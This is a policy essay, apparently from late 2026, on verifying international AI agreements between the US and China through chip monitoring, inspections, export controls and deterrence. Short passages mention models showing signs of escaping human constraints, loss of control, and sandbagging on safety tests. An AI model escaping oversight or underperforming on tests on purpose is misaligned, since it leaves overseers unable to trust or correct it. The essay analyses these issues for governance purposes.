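A state that opens a data center to inspectors risks having its models or data stolen, its military work exposed, and information leaked that would help a saboteur. If the agreement also puts new controls into the chips, a foreign power might be able to use those controls to switch the chips off.

Theft is a greater danger in AI inspections than in nuclear ones, because anyone who copies a model's parameters has the finished product. The largest Llama 3 model takes up 810 gigabytes, which would fit on a pocket-sized drive.

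Readings that inspectors take for verification can also reveal a model's details. Suppose they know that a cluster has 16,384 H100s, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and that its power dips every six seconds. Each training step then takes about 3.9 × 10¹⁹ operations. Dividing by six, as in the standard estimate of training compute, gives the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens in a batch:

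3.9 × 10¹⁹ / 6 ≈ 6.6 × 10¹⁸

If the inspectors guess that a batch has 16 million tokens, they can work out that the model has about 400 billion parameters. A probe on a single chip could reveal more, because the energy per operation depends partly on the numbers the chip multiplies, which include the model's parameters. Extracting billions of parameters this way would be far harder than extracting a secret key, but an operator still has good reason to keep the raw readings from a rival.

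Inspections can reveal military work even if inspectors never see a file. Daley points out that records of chip use could show which sites support national security, how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Records of outages would show how reliable the chips are. States hide their weaknesses as well as their strengths, and in the 1930s Britain opposed arms inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen. A government also has to consider what a rival might use future AI systems to infer from records that look harmless today.

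Satellite images already show a large data centre's cooling units and generators, so disclosing its address would help saboteurs little. Inspectors inside could learn much more, such as which hall holds the most important cluster and which transformer has no spare. They might also install equipment that serves as a backdoor.

### The H20 dispute

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over concerns that outsiders could track its H20 chips and turn them off remotely (Fortune, 2025). The H20 is a less powerful AI chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator referred to American lawmakers who wanted tracking in exported chips. It also claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for location tracking and remote shutdown was mature.

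The Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia and told it to explain the alleged backdoor risks of its H20 chip and submit supporting documents. According to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), Chinese law does not usually treat a summons as a penalty. An Nvidia spokesperson replied the same evening that the company's chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely.

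In August, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* expanded on this, arguing that a built-in off-switch would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. It cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a backdoor for the government. Security researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and its existence made users trust their systems less. Nvidia contrasts such hardware with optional software that the user controls, like the feature that finds a lost phone.

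The Chinese statement treated tracking and shutdown as one threat, but the American bill it alluded to would have required only location checks, as Export Compliance Daily (2025) noted. A chip can respond to a timing request without having a remote shutdown function. However, both functions could rely on firmware that the owner cannot change and a secret key that the manufacturer installed, so a foreign buyer cannot easily confirm that a chip has only one of them.

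A denial from the manufacturer does not solve this problem, and laboratory tests may not either. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of methods for checking a chip's design and production, which concluded that no single method gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. For example, an attacker could alter the chemical treatment of a few transistors or swap one piece of silicon inside the package.

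Later events will not have reassured Beijing. When Nvidia described its location-reporting software in December 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* stressed that customers had to opt in. Nvidia has since made such monitoring compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company also announced a new team for national security and global intelligence.

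None of this is evidence that the H20 had a backdoor, and software that reports a chip's location is not an off-switch. But Nvidia defended itself in 2025 partly by distinguishing hidden controls from software that customers choose to use, and some customers no longer have that choice. China would have less reason for suspicion if it had helped design the tracking system and could inspect it, as a shared registry would require.

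### Sensors and fingerprints that reveal less

Monitoring needs what Daley calls "filterability". The equipment should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on.

One solution is a sensor that gives only a yes or a no. The United States and the Soviet Union used one under the 1987 treaty that banned their land-based intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they could not accept such inspections at their own factories. The inspections that replaced this proposal, described by Coe and Vaynman, included a sensor at one Soviet factory that showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

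In a data centre, a sealed power meter could similarly report only whether it had detected training. But if it reported every five minutes, it would still reveal when each training run started and stopped, and so how often a laboratory begins a new experiment. One report a day would reveal much less, and the site-wide test that Kimpson and colleagues simulated works over that period.

The parties could also agree on a meter too slow to record finer details. Two readings a second were enough in that simulation. Even that rate would reveal the length of a training step, so the raw readings would have to stay inside the box. An alarm would not be conclusive, so the verifier would have to investigate it and would then need the wider access that the sensor was meant to avoid.

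The network device designed by Cankaya and colleagues sends the verifier only hashes, which serve as fingerprints of the data, instead of the data itself. But in the usual arrangement, the device sits where the data centre has already decrypted incoming traffic, so customers' messages pass through it in readable form. The operator must also keep the data behind the hashes for as long as the agreement requires, and this archive would be a target for thieves. Guards would still have to make sure nobody had hidden a transmitter in the data centre or the checking facility, a task that Cankaya and colleagues leave to others.

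What the equipment collects matters as much as how it protects that information. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) suggests that firmware should record only a limited set of facts, such as snapshots of the parameters or whether a run has crossed a compute threshold, and not the training data. A company might accept sharing a snapshot with its own regulator, but between rival states, the snapshot would be the secret the operator most wants to protect. Shavit's scheme therefore gives inspectors a hash of the parameters instead.

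### A cluster that both sides inspect

Some checks need the model itself, such as a test of whether it can help someone make a weapon. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes running these checks in a data centre that both sides have verified and that keeps the inputs private. Harack and colleagues think that this data centre, together with simple monitoring hardware in ordinary ones, could make rules on AI development verifiable within a few years, given a serious effort. Baker and colleagues list building such data centres among the work still to be done.

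The operator would have to bring its most valuable file, the model, into a building that its rival's engineers had helped to equip. If the cluster released only yes-or-no answers, nobody could use them to steal the model, because the model is 810 gigabytes, or about 6.5 trillion bits, and each answer conveys at most one bit. A single answer could still reveal a secret, such as whether the training data included photographs of a certain submarine. The two sides would therefore have to agree on the questions in advance and limit their number.

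The two states could hand the cluster to a neutral organisation that reports only whether each side is complying. Coe and Vaynman say this would remove the conflict between inspection and secrecy in principle, but only if both states trust the organisation to report cheating and to keep spies out. The United Nations inspectors in Iraq failed to keep spies out.

Cryptography could reduce the need for trust. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything more. Daley accepts that a well-specified proof can limit what it discloses, under stated assumptions, but no proof can determine how much remaining risk a government should accept. Research on minimal disclosure has so far measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, which are much simpler than a whole inspection system facing a hostile state.

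### Equipment that both sides can take apart

Open hardware designs and random dismantling of monitoring equipment address the fear that the equipment hides a way to steal data or damage the site. Ansari cites a framework for AI audits whose highest level includes destructive testing of hardware. The framework itself describes that level as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

Random sampling is also less effective against a spy than against a cheating operator, because breaking a training limit takes thousands of chips, while a spy may need only one device in the right room. Suppose a verifier supplies 1,000 sensors and the operator takes 100 of them apart. If the verifier has tampered with 100 sensors, the operator is almost certain to find at least one. If it has tampered with only one, the chance of finding it is 10%. The operator can make spying harder by deciding at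 the last moment where each sensor goes.

For mechanisms that can switch chips off, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. If chips run only while both the United States and China sign their licences, either state can shut down the other's data centres by refusing to sign. If chips keep running until both agree to stop them, a violator can veto its own punishment. Requiring four of seven signatures would remove both vetoes, but a coalition of the others could then outvote any state. States that expect to be outvoted might accept only devices that report violations but cannot act on them.

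### Nuclear inspection

The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, found ways to inspect each other's weapons without exposing the designs. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* describes treaties under which each side declared the number, types and locations of its weapons. Each then checked the other's declaration with satellites and on-site inspections, which mostly involved simple measurements. Under the 2010 New START treaty, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their shape.

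The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) goes further at civilian nuclear plants. Ansari lists its methods as nuclear material accounting, inspections, remote surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite images. Scher and colleagues cite the agency's growing use of round-the-clock surveillance as a precedent for continuous monitoring of data centres. But most of these plants belong to countries without nuclear weapons, and the agency does not examine those countries' most closely guarded military technology.

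Confirming that an object is a real warhead is a closer parallel to checking a secret model, because the measurements that identify a warhead also reveal its design. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes two techniques that American national laboratories have developed. Inspectors can compare the object with a template, or "golden copy", that they have already authenticated. They can also use an information barrier, which takes sensitive measurements but keeps the data inside a protected system. According to the paper, radiation spectra contain so much information that it is hard to prove they hold no secrets. Both sides must also trust the barrier, since the owner may suspect that it stores the data and the inspector may suspect that it approves everything.

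The comparison between nuclear and AI inspection fails in several places. A type of warhead can stay the same for decades, so one template can serve many inspections, but the work in a data centre changes with every new model and software update. Kimpson's chip monitor would need a new supervised baseline each time. Counting covered warheads is useful because a warhead's purpose is known, but counting covered racks of chips wouldn't show what the chips are doing. The monitoring system for nuclear test bans has about 300 sensor stations that can detect distant explosions, but training a model produces no shock wave that could be detected from another country.

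Private companies also own most of the sites that AI inspectors would visit. Bernabei and colleagues expect these companies to object on grounds of privacy and trade secrets, as Apple did in 2016 when the FBI asked it to help unlock a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI hired someone else to break into the phone before the court heard the dispute, so it remains unclear whether the US government can force a company to cooperate in this way.

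Even in nuclear arms control, technical advice did not determine how much inspection was enough. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year allowed underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspections.

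### Leaving out military sites

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman defend this exemption, arguing that imperfect monitoring can be enough. Inspections at the bases could have given the United States targeting information, so Iran might have rejected a deal that required them. An agreement on AI could similarly leave out military data centres.

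That exemption was tolerable because explosives tests alone do not produce a bomb. Iran also needed uranium or plutonium, and inspectors were watching the plants that could make either. But once an exempt data centre has its chips, it can train a forbidden model without anything more from a monitored site.

The size of the gap therefore depends on how many chips the exemption covers. By Epoch AI's figures, the United States had the equivalent of about 14 million H100s at the end of 2025. If it exempted 1% of them, the exempt chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three weeks at 40% utilisation. China would have to take the Pentagon's word that they had not, and a Chinese exemption would leave the United States in the same position.

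Scher and colleagues' draft treaty tries to avoid a complete exemption. Its technical body would choose checks for each site based on how likely the site is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security. Where no method gives enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors or approved equipment would confirm that they stayed off. A defence ministry is unlikely to accept that for a data centre it relies on.

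A less drastic arrangement would let inspectors count the chips and check the cables between them before any secret work began, then monitor only the site's perimeter. They could measure the site's power draw, heat and network traffic from there, and make sure that no more chips went in. If the cables joined the chips only in small groups, training a large model would be slower and less efficient. The state would still reveal how much computing power the site had, and training methods that need less communication between chips would make the cable limits less effective.

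Harack and colleagues expect severe political resistance to detailed rules on mobile AI devices in sensitive fields such as weapons. A limit on training can exempt the processors inside weapons, as long as they stay there, because chips scattered across drones and missiles would be poor tools for training a large model. Exempting anything a government calls military would be far more dangerous, because the government could move a company's training cluster onto a base, out of inspectors' reach.

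## Chips in the rivalry between states

A government deciding how many of its data centres to open to inspectors must consider how valuable the chips inside are to it. The United States restricts which AI chips China can buy, and China is building its own chip industry so that it won't have to buy them. Both policies affect how many chips a verifier would have to find and whether either side would trust the equipment that counts them.

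### Why governments treat chips as a security matter

Armed forces and intelligence agencies can use the same general-purpose models as companies, for example to sort intercepted messages or find flaws in enemy software. More chips let a state train better models and run more copies of them at once. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls advanced chips "the foundation on which advanced militaries are going to be built". In June testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) pointed to Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, as proof of AI's risks and opportunities in cyber operations. Carson and Feith were arguing for tighter export controls, but the cyber part of their case is no longer based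 on forecasts. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a cybersecurity test.

Economic and military motives are hard to separate because the same chips can serve both customers and the armed forces. The United States, which has received most of the AI computing power sold since 2022, can sell AI services abroad and decide who may rent its chips. Selling the chips themselves brings in money now but strengthens a possible rival later.

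Both countries also depend on Taiwan, which China claims and the United States arms. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips there. It has begun production in Arizona, but duplicating its fabs, packaging lines and suppliers takes years. A war or blockade would cut off most new AI chips for everyone. Existing data centres would keep running, so the country with the larger installed stock would hold its lead until its chips wore out. If American export controls keep China from buying TSMC's best chips, China loses less when production stops, although Chinese companies that rent or smuggle those chips would still suffer.

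The packaging lines in Taiwan are also among the best places to count chips for an AI agreement, and a crisis there would make them unavailable. Even in peacetime, China would object to Taiwan signing a treaty as a state. The International Atomic Energy Agency has worked around the same problem by inspecting Taiwan's nuclear plants under a 1971 agreement that also involves the United States.

Governments also worry about losing control of AI, meaning that a system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. In November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It describes leading models as already showing signs of escaping human constraints and raises the possibility that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten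 human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay does not commit the government to anything. In a narrower, official step that month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

American statements have been less consistent. On September 14, according to the Associated Press, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". By early November, Reuters reported, he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

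Fear of losing control of AI gives both governments a reason to limit it together. The same fear gives each government a reason to want more chips than the other if it believes its own laboratories are more careful.

### Export controls from 2022 to early 2026

In October 2022, the US export-control agency, BIS, restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines used to make them. A year later, it closed a loophole that had let Nvidia sell China versions of its chips with slower chip-to-chip links. In December 2024, it extended the restrictions to high-bandwidth memory.

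In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for AI chips almost everywhere, with different terms for different groups of countries. It also covered the parameters of some trained models. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

The United States then loosened its controls on some chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) lets officials consider sales to China case by case. To qualify, a chip must score below 21,000 on total processing performance, about 1.3 times the H100's score, and have less than 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. The Bureau names Nvidia's H200 as an example. Newer Blackwell chips are well above the limit.

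### Chips abroad that serve Chinese companies

The controls applied to shipping a chip to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chip in another country. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of Aivres, a Californian server maker owned by China's Inspur Group. Washington had blacklisted Inspur in 2023 but not Aivres. Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia, including more than $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips. Chinese customers such as ByteDance and Alibaba ended up using the servers.

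A November 2026 rule closes much of this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presents it in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for what most people call AI. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although BIS is part of the Commerce Department.

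The rule took effect on November 19, when it was published in the Federal Register, three days after BIS filed the text for public inspection, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS dated its announcement November 15, and ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story from the following day, incorrectly describes the rule as taking effect immediately.

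The rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, which includes China. Significant means more than 12 million points of total processing performance:

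12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

A training run on 760 H100s at 40% utilisation would take 38 days for 10²⁴ FLOP, just over a year for 10²⁵ and about ten years for 10²⁶. The threshold is therefore strict compared with those in proposed AI agreements. It is also based on capacity, so nobody has to establish whether the customer is training a model or only running one. However, the rule's stated aim, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), is to stop companies from "countries of concern" from using American chips to train advanced models.

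The threshold applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share work and copy data as a single system. A Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers and train a model across them, using methods that rarely require the sites to exchange data. To prevent that, someone would have to compare the providers' customer lists.

The rule covers later changes of use, so it also applies to a data centre that takes on Chinese customers after its chips arrive. Centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legality of past arrangements contestable. BIS is taking public comments until January 19.

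Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export classification for model parameters.

The rule could hurt Chinese developers considerably. In November, The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, a leading Chinese laboratory, expected the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas data centres. This forecast comes from people with an interest in the outcome, and the grace period for existing services has not yet ended.

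### Three bills in Congress

The annual defence bill now includes three measures on chip exports. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say over export licences, much as it has over arms sales, and would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. An earlier version set the period at two years, according to a July summary from the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chip-making machines to China as tightly as the United States does. The third is the Chip Security Act, which includes location checks.

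The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8 in April, according to American Compass, a month after it passed the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on December 9 that Congress had not yet passed the annual defence bill but was on track to do so within days. A year earlier, Nvidia had successfully lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the bill. This time, Nvidia's position was weaker because of anger over chips diverted to China and over chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive.

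### China's responses

China has objected to the new controls while reducing its need for American chips. In July 2026, it denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). It had already summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20. When the United States agreed to consider H200 sales, China approved some imports and held back others, according to Lawfare. Huawei's output is on course to almost double in 2026.

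China can also restrict supplies that other countries need. In October 2025, it announced broad controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and chip-making equipment, then suspended them as part of a trade truce. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), both the suspension and the tariff truce were due to expire on November 10, 2026, but the Associated Press still described a "fragile truce on trade" on November 16. Both countries have reason to be cautious about new restrictions as long as each can stop the other's factories.

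### Do controls help verification?

Export controls and verification both require knowing where chips are. But export controls keep chips from a rival regardless of what the rival promises, while verification lets the rival have chips and checks how it uses them.

Supporters of controls argue that they preserve leverage. The research firm Rhodium Group has estimated how much. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, compares two American policies. Under the looser one, Chinese companies could rent American chips, but only through the large American cloud companies. Under the stricter one, the United States would enforce its limits on renting, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. The table shows how many times more computing power the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese companies could use:

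| American policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 17 times | 5 times |

In 2027, the stricter policy would double the gap from 6 times to 12 times. An offer to sell China chips in return for inspections would then carry a lot of leverage. If Chinese factories do well after that, the gap would shrink to 5 times within three years, even under strict controls. The leverage could fade before the most secure checks are ready, because Ansari does not expect treaty-grade meters to reach enough of the world's chips before late 2031. The estimates also suggest that the MATCH Act, which is aimed at Chinese factories, could matter more by 2030 than a ban on chip sales.

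Leverage from export controls helps verification only if Washington is willing to trade it for inspections, and many supporters of the controls want to use it differently. Rhodium Group describes a camp, including Anthropic, that wants to protect the American lead as AI approaches full recursive self-improvement, the point at which models build their successors without human help. This camp argues that the United States can risk slowing its own development only if China slows down in parallel. Controls would then serve part of an agreement's purpose by slowing China without its consent. They could not fully replace an agreement, because China makes its own chips. A cluster built from a fifth of Huawei's nominal 2026 chip output could finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest limit in current proposals, in about five and a half months.

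Enforcing export controls also funds tracking tools that an agreement could reuse. The November rule requires overseas data centres to identify their end users, which timing a chip's replies cannot do. But enforcement has been slow so far. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, but BIS did not add the company to its export blacklist until November 23, 2026, after the scandal over Huang.

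Export controls probably reduce the total number of chips in China while raising the share that is hard to find. Inspectors don't have to search China for chips that never reach it, but a ban also pushes buyers towards smugglers, whose chips are missing from the records. Reporters could follow Aivres's servers because the exports were lawful and left shipping papers. Nobody has comparable papers for the chips that smugglers moved into China.

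Opponents of controls say these measures lead China to distrust foreign chips. The H20 dispute supports this argument, because the Chinese regulator cited American proposals to track exported chips. The wording of the new bills won't ease that distrust. According to the Office of Senator Jim Banks, the AI Overwatch Act would have the Commerce Department write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" for winning the race against "Communist China". Location checks are in the same package, so a Chinese official could reasonably see them as part of an effort to contain the country. An agreement could still use location checks, but probably not through a system run by the United States.

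It is less clear that controls caused the split into separate supply chains. Huang, whose company Nvidia has sales at stake, and others who favour looser rules argue that tighter ones speed up Chinese self-reliance. The growth of Huawei and Cambricon fits that argument. But China made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in 2015, seven years before the main controls, and it held back some H200 imports after Washington relaxed its policy. Rhodium Group expects Beijing to keep pursuing self-reliance even if American policy falls between the two scenarios. Controls have probably sped up a separation that China wanted anyway, and removing them now might not reverse it.

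Stopping Chinese companies from renting chips abroad would hinder verification more directly. A company that trains in Malaysia leaves records with a data centre that a third government can inspect. If it moves the work to Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia, there may be no records outside China. Rhodium Group's looser policy would at least let American cloud companies see how many chips each Chinese customer used and for how long. China would have no such view of American training, so this would be one-sided surveillance rather than mutual verification. The policy would also give Chinese developers more computing power. American policymakers therefore have to choose between limiting Chinese access to chips and keeping more of the chips that Chinese companies use where outsiders can monitor them.

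### Deterrence by sabotage

Another proposal relies on threats instead of consent. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, describe what they call mutual assured AI malfunction. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war it could not survive. The three argue that if one state seemed about to gain AI powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, and that each state would hold back because it knew this. They believe the great powers are already in this position.

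The sabotage could start with spies inside a laboratory quietly spoiling a training run. Hackers could attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, and as a last resort a state could bomb the building. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that states make these steps clear to one another in advance and build large data centres far from cities. They also favour inspections that confirm compliance without exposing secrets, because a state that can see its rival is complying has less reason to attack. Separately, they want governments to track AI chips closely enough to keep them from terrorists and rogue states.

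To carry out the threat, a state needs to know that a dangerous project exists, which buildings it uses and how close it is to success. Satellites can find most large, unconcealed data centres, but they cannot distinguish a forbidden training run from a chatbot service. The state may also have little time to find out, because a very large cluster can finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks.

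The attacker also has to know what the developer would have left after an attack. If the developer has a recent checkpoint and a second cluster, it loses only the work done since that checkpoint when the first cluster is destroyed. A lasting setback would require disabling much of the country's computing power, or attacking again each time the project resumed.

Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that states cannot reliably observe one another's progress. Chips and buildings are visible, but a decisive advance might come from a better algorithm. It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but Rhodium Group describes self-improving AI as a spectrum, and laboratories have used AI for years to write code and tune chips. Two governments could disagree in good faith about whether one of them had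 advanced far enough to justify an attack.

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so rivals might doubt a threat to attack a data centre in either country, and the threat would then fail to deter them. If they did believe it, a mistake could start a war. American officials misread Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors in the 1990s, and officials trying to work out what a computer was calculating would have less evidence.

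Supporters can reply that deterrence doesn't require certainty. A government might hold back because its rival could have a spy in the laboratory. That is plausible for a large project with thousands of employees, but the same fear gives the government a reason to spread its chips over many sites, put some underground and keep the staff small. These precautions would make a later agreement harder to verify. A chip registry could also help a rival choose targets, because the addresses that reassure it would tell it where to strike.

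### The US-China talks of 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and by September, fears of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for his next meeting with Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The two governments prepared for their first official talks on AI since Trump's return to office. Pao reports that the planned agenda covered monitoring AI-enabled cyberattacks and a proposal for laboratories in both countries to share threat information. The Americans also wanted to discuss Chinese companies that copy American models through distillation or steal intellectual property.

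The talks took place in Manhattan on September 20, four days before Xi was due at the White House. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. Bessent called this a communication channel, not a treaty, and said moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important.

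Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that the talks did not cover export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment. Stanciuc notes that these controls are what Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that they had covered AI. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua listed AI among the subjects but did not mention the American proposal, and Beijing did not say whether it accepted the proposal. The two sides agreed to meet again about AI but set no date, place or format.

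The United States left chips out, so it did not have to trade its controls for a modest first step, but China also had no new reason to accept one. On November 16, as Trump left for Asia expecting to meet Xi for the third time that year, the administration made public its rule on overseas data centres.

An agreement to report AI incidents requires no monitoring of chips, because each government decides for itself what to report. This makes it easy to reach but also easy to evade. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1971, promising to warn each other of nuclear accidents that might lead to war. Eight months later they signed their first limits on long-range missiles and used satellites to check compliance. Checking a limit on AI training would also require evidence from inside data centers.

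## Which agreements chip monitoring could support

The amount of evidence a verifier needs depends on what the parties have promised, but some researchers argue that one monitoring system could check many kinds of promise. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design based on network taps that could distinguish inference from training and confirm that chips run only approved models. According to Baker and colleagues, this might work because, whatever the rule, most of the effort goes into establishing which models, data and code an operator used. Once inspectors know that, they can run whichever tests the rule requires.

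Amodo, a group that builds verification tools, is more guarded. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* explains that some tools can check several rules while others fit only a single claim. Comparing the main kinds of agreement supports the cautious view:

| Agreement | What the verifier must establish | What chip monitoring contributes | What it leaves open |
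|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training size | The total compute behind each model | Chip counts, signs of training, records to rerun | What a model below the cap can do |
| Pause in training | That no large run is under way | Signs of training, or confirmation that chips are off | Research on small clusters |
| Reporting or licensing of large runs | That reports match the actual runs | Signs of unreported runs | Whether a report describes the model fairly |
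| Required safety tests | That the deployed model is the one that passed | A fingerprint of the running model | Whether the tests are any good |
| Limits on deployment | Which models run, and on what scale | Chip counts, rerun samples of answers | Copies running elsewhere |
| Shared access to compute | That each party gets its share and uses it as agreed | Location and hours of use | The purpose of the work |
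| Ban on particular uses | What people do with the answers | Very little | Nearly everything |

A complete pause is the simplest agreement to check, because any large training run is a violation and the verifier does not have to add up operations. If the parties also switch their chips off, a power meter and a few inspectors are enough. Koopmanschap and Barten treat shutdown as the reliable fallback when every other method leaves doubt. Few governments would accept a shutdown, however, because it would also end the chatbots and other services that run on the same chips. If inference continues, the verifier again has to rule out reinforcement learning disguised as ordinary use.

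A cap on training size requires more bookkeeping. Inspectors have to add up the work that thousands of chips did on one model over several months, and the parties have to agree beforehand which operations count. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, counts operations in low-precision number formats without discounting them, so that a developer can't shrink the total by changing format.

Missing a training run does less harm under a reporting rule than under a ban, because the government lacks information it may still obtain later, whereas a run missed under a ban means the forbidden model exists. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that the EU, the United States and China already have laws or initiatives that make developers report on their own systems, and that such reports do not replace outside checks. Chip monitoring could provide one of those checks. For example, if an operator reports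 no training at a site where 40,000 chips show activity typical of training for a month, the government would have grounds to ask for an explanation.

An agreement could require developers to run safety tests on new models. Baker and colleagues give the example of testing how much a model would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. The operator would give the verifier a hash of the model, and the two sides would run the tests on a cluster they both trust. Inspectors would then rerun a sample of answers from the commercial data centre to confirm that the same model produced them. Chip monitoring would help only with this last step. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability during a test, as an open problem in model evaluation.

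Sharing compute is easier for the provider to control than shipping chips abroad. If the provider keeps the chips in its own building and rents out time on them, it can count the hours and withdraw access. If it ships them abroad, it has to rely on location checks and inspections.

### What a count of operations leaves out

Two developers could each spend 9 × 10²³ operations on models of the same size, and only one might train its model to refuse requests for help with weapons. Chip counts and power readings would look much the same for both, so they would do little to show which developer had done this training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges this limit and suggests that an ideal agreement might allow a model only after international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. It uses compute thresholds as a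 stand-in because AI safety is not yet understood well enough for such an agreement.

Later misuse is also hard to catch. The largest Llama 3 model runs on 16 H100s, and MIRI's draft requires registration only above that number. Someone with a copy of a model that size could therefore run it without having to register. If the model were dangerous, the verifier's records would show only that its developer had trained it lawfully some years earlier.

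Chip monitoring misses small experiments for the same reason. A researcher looking for a more efficient training method may need only a few chips for a week, and if the method works, everyone else needs less compute. In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues propose monitoring researchers as well as chips. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, while some 70,000 people attend the leading conferences. Their proposed checks include interviews, records of where former AI researchers now work, and auditors placed inside high-risk organisations. They acknowledge that these checks might miss a handful of people exploring a different approach to AI on ordinary computers.

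### Thresholds in law and in proposals

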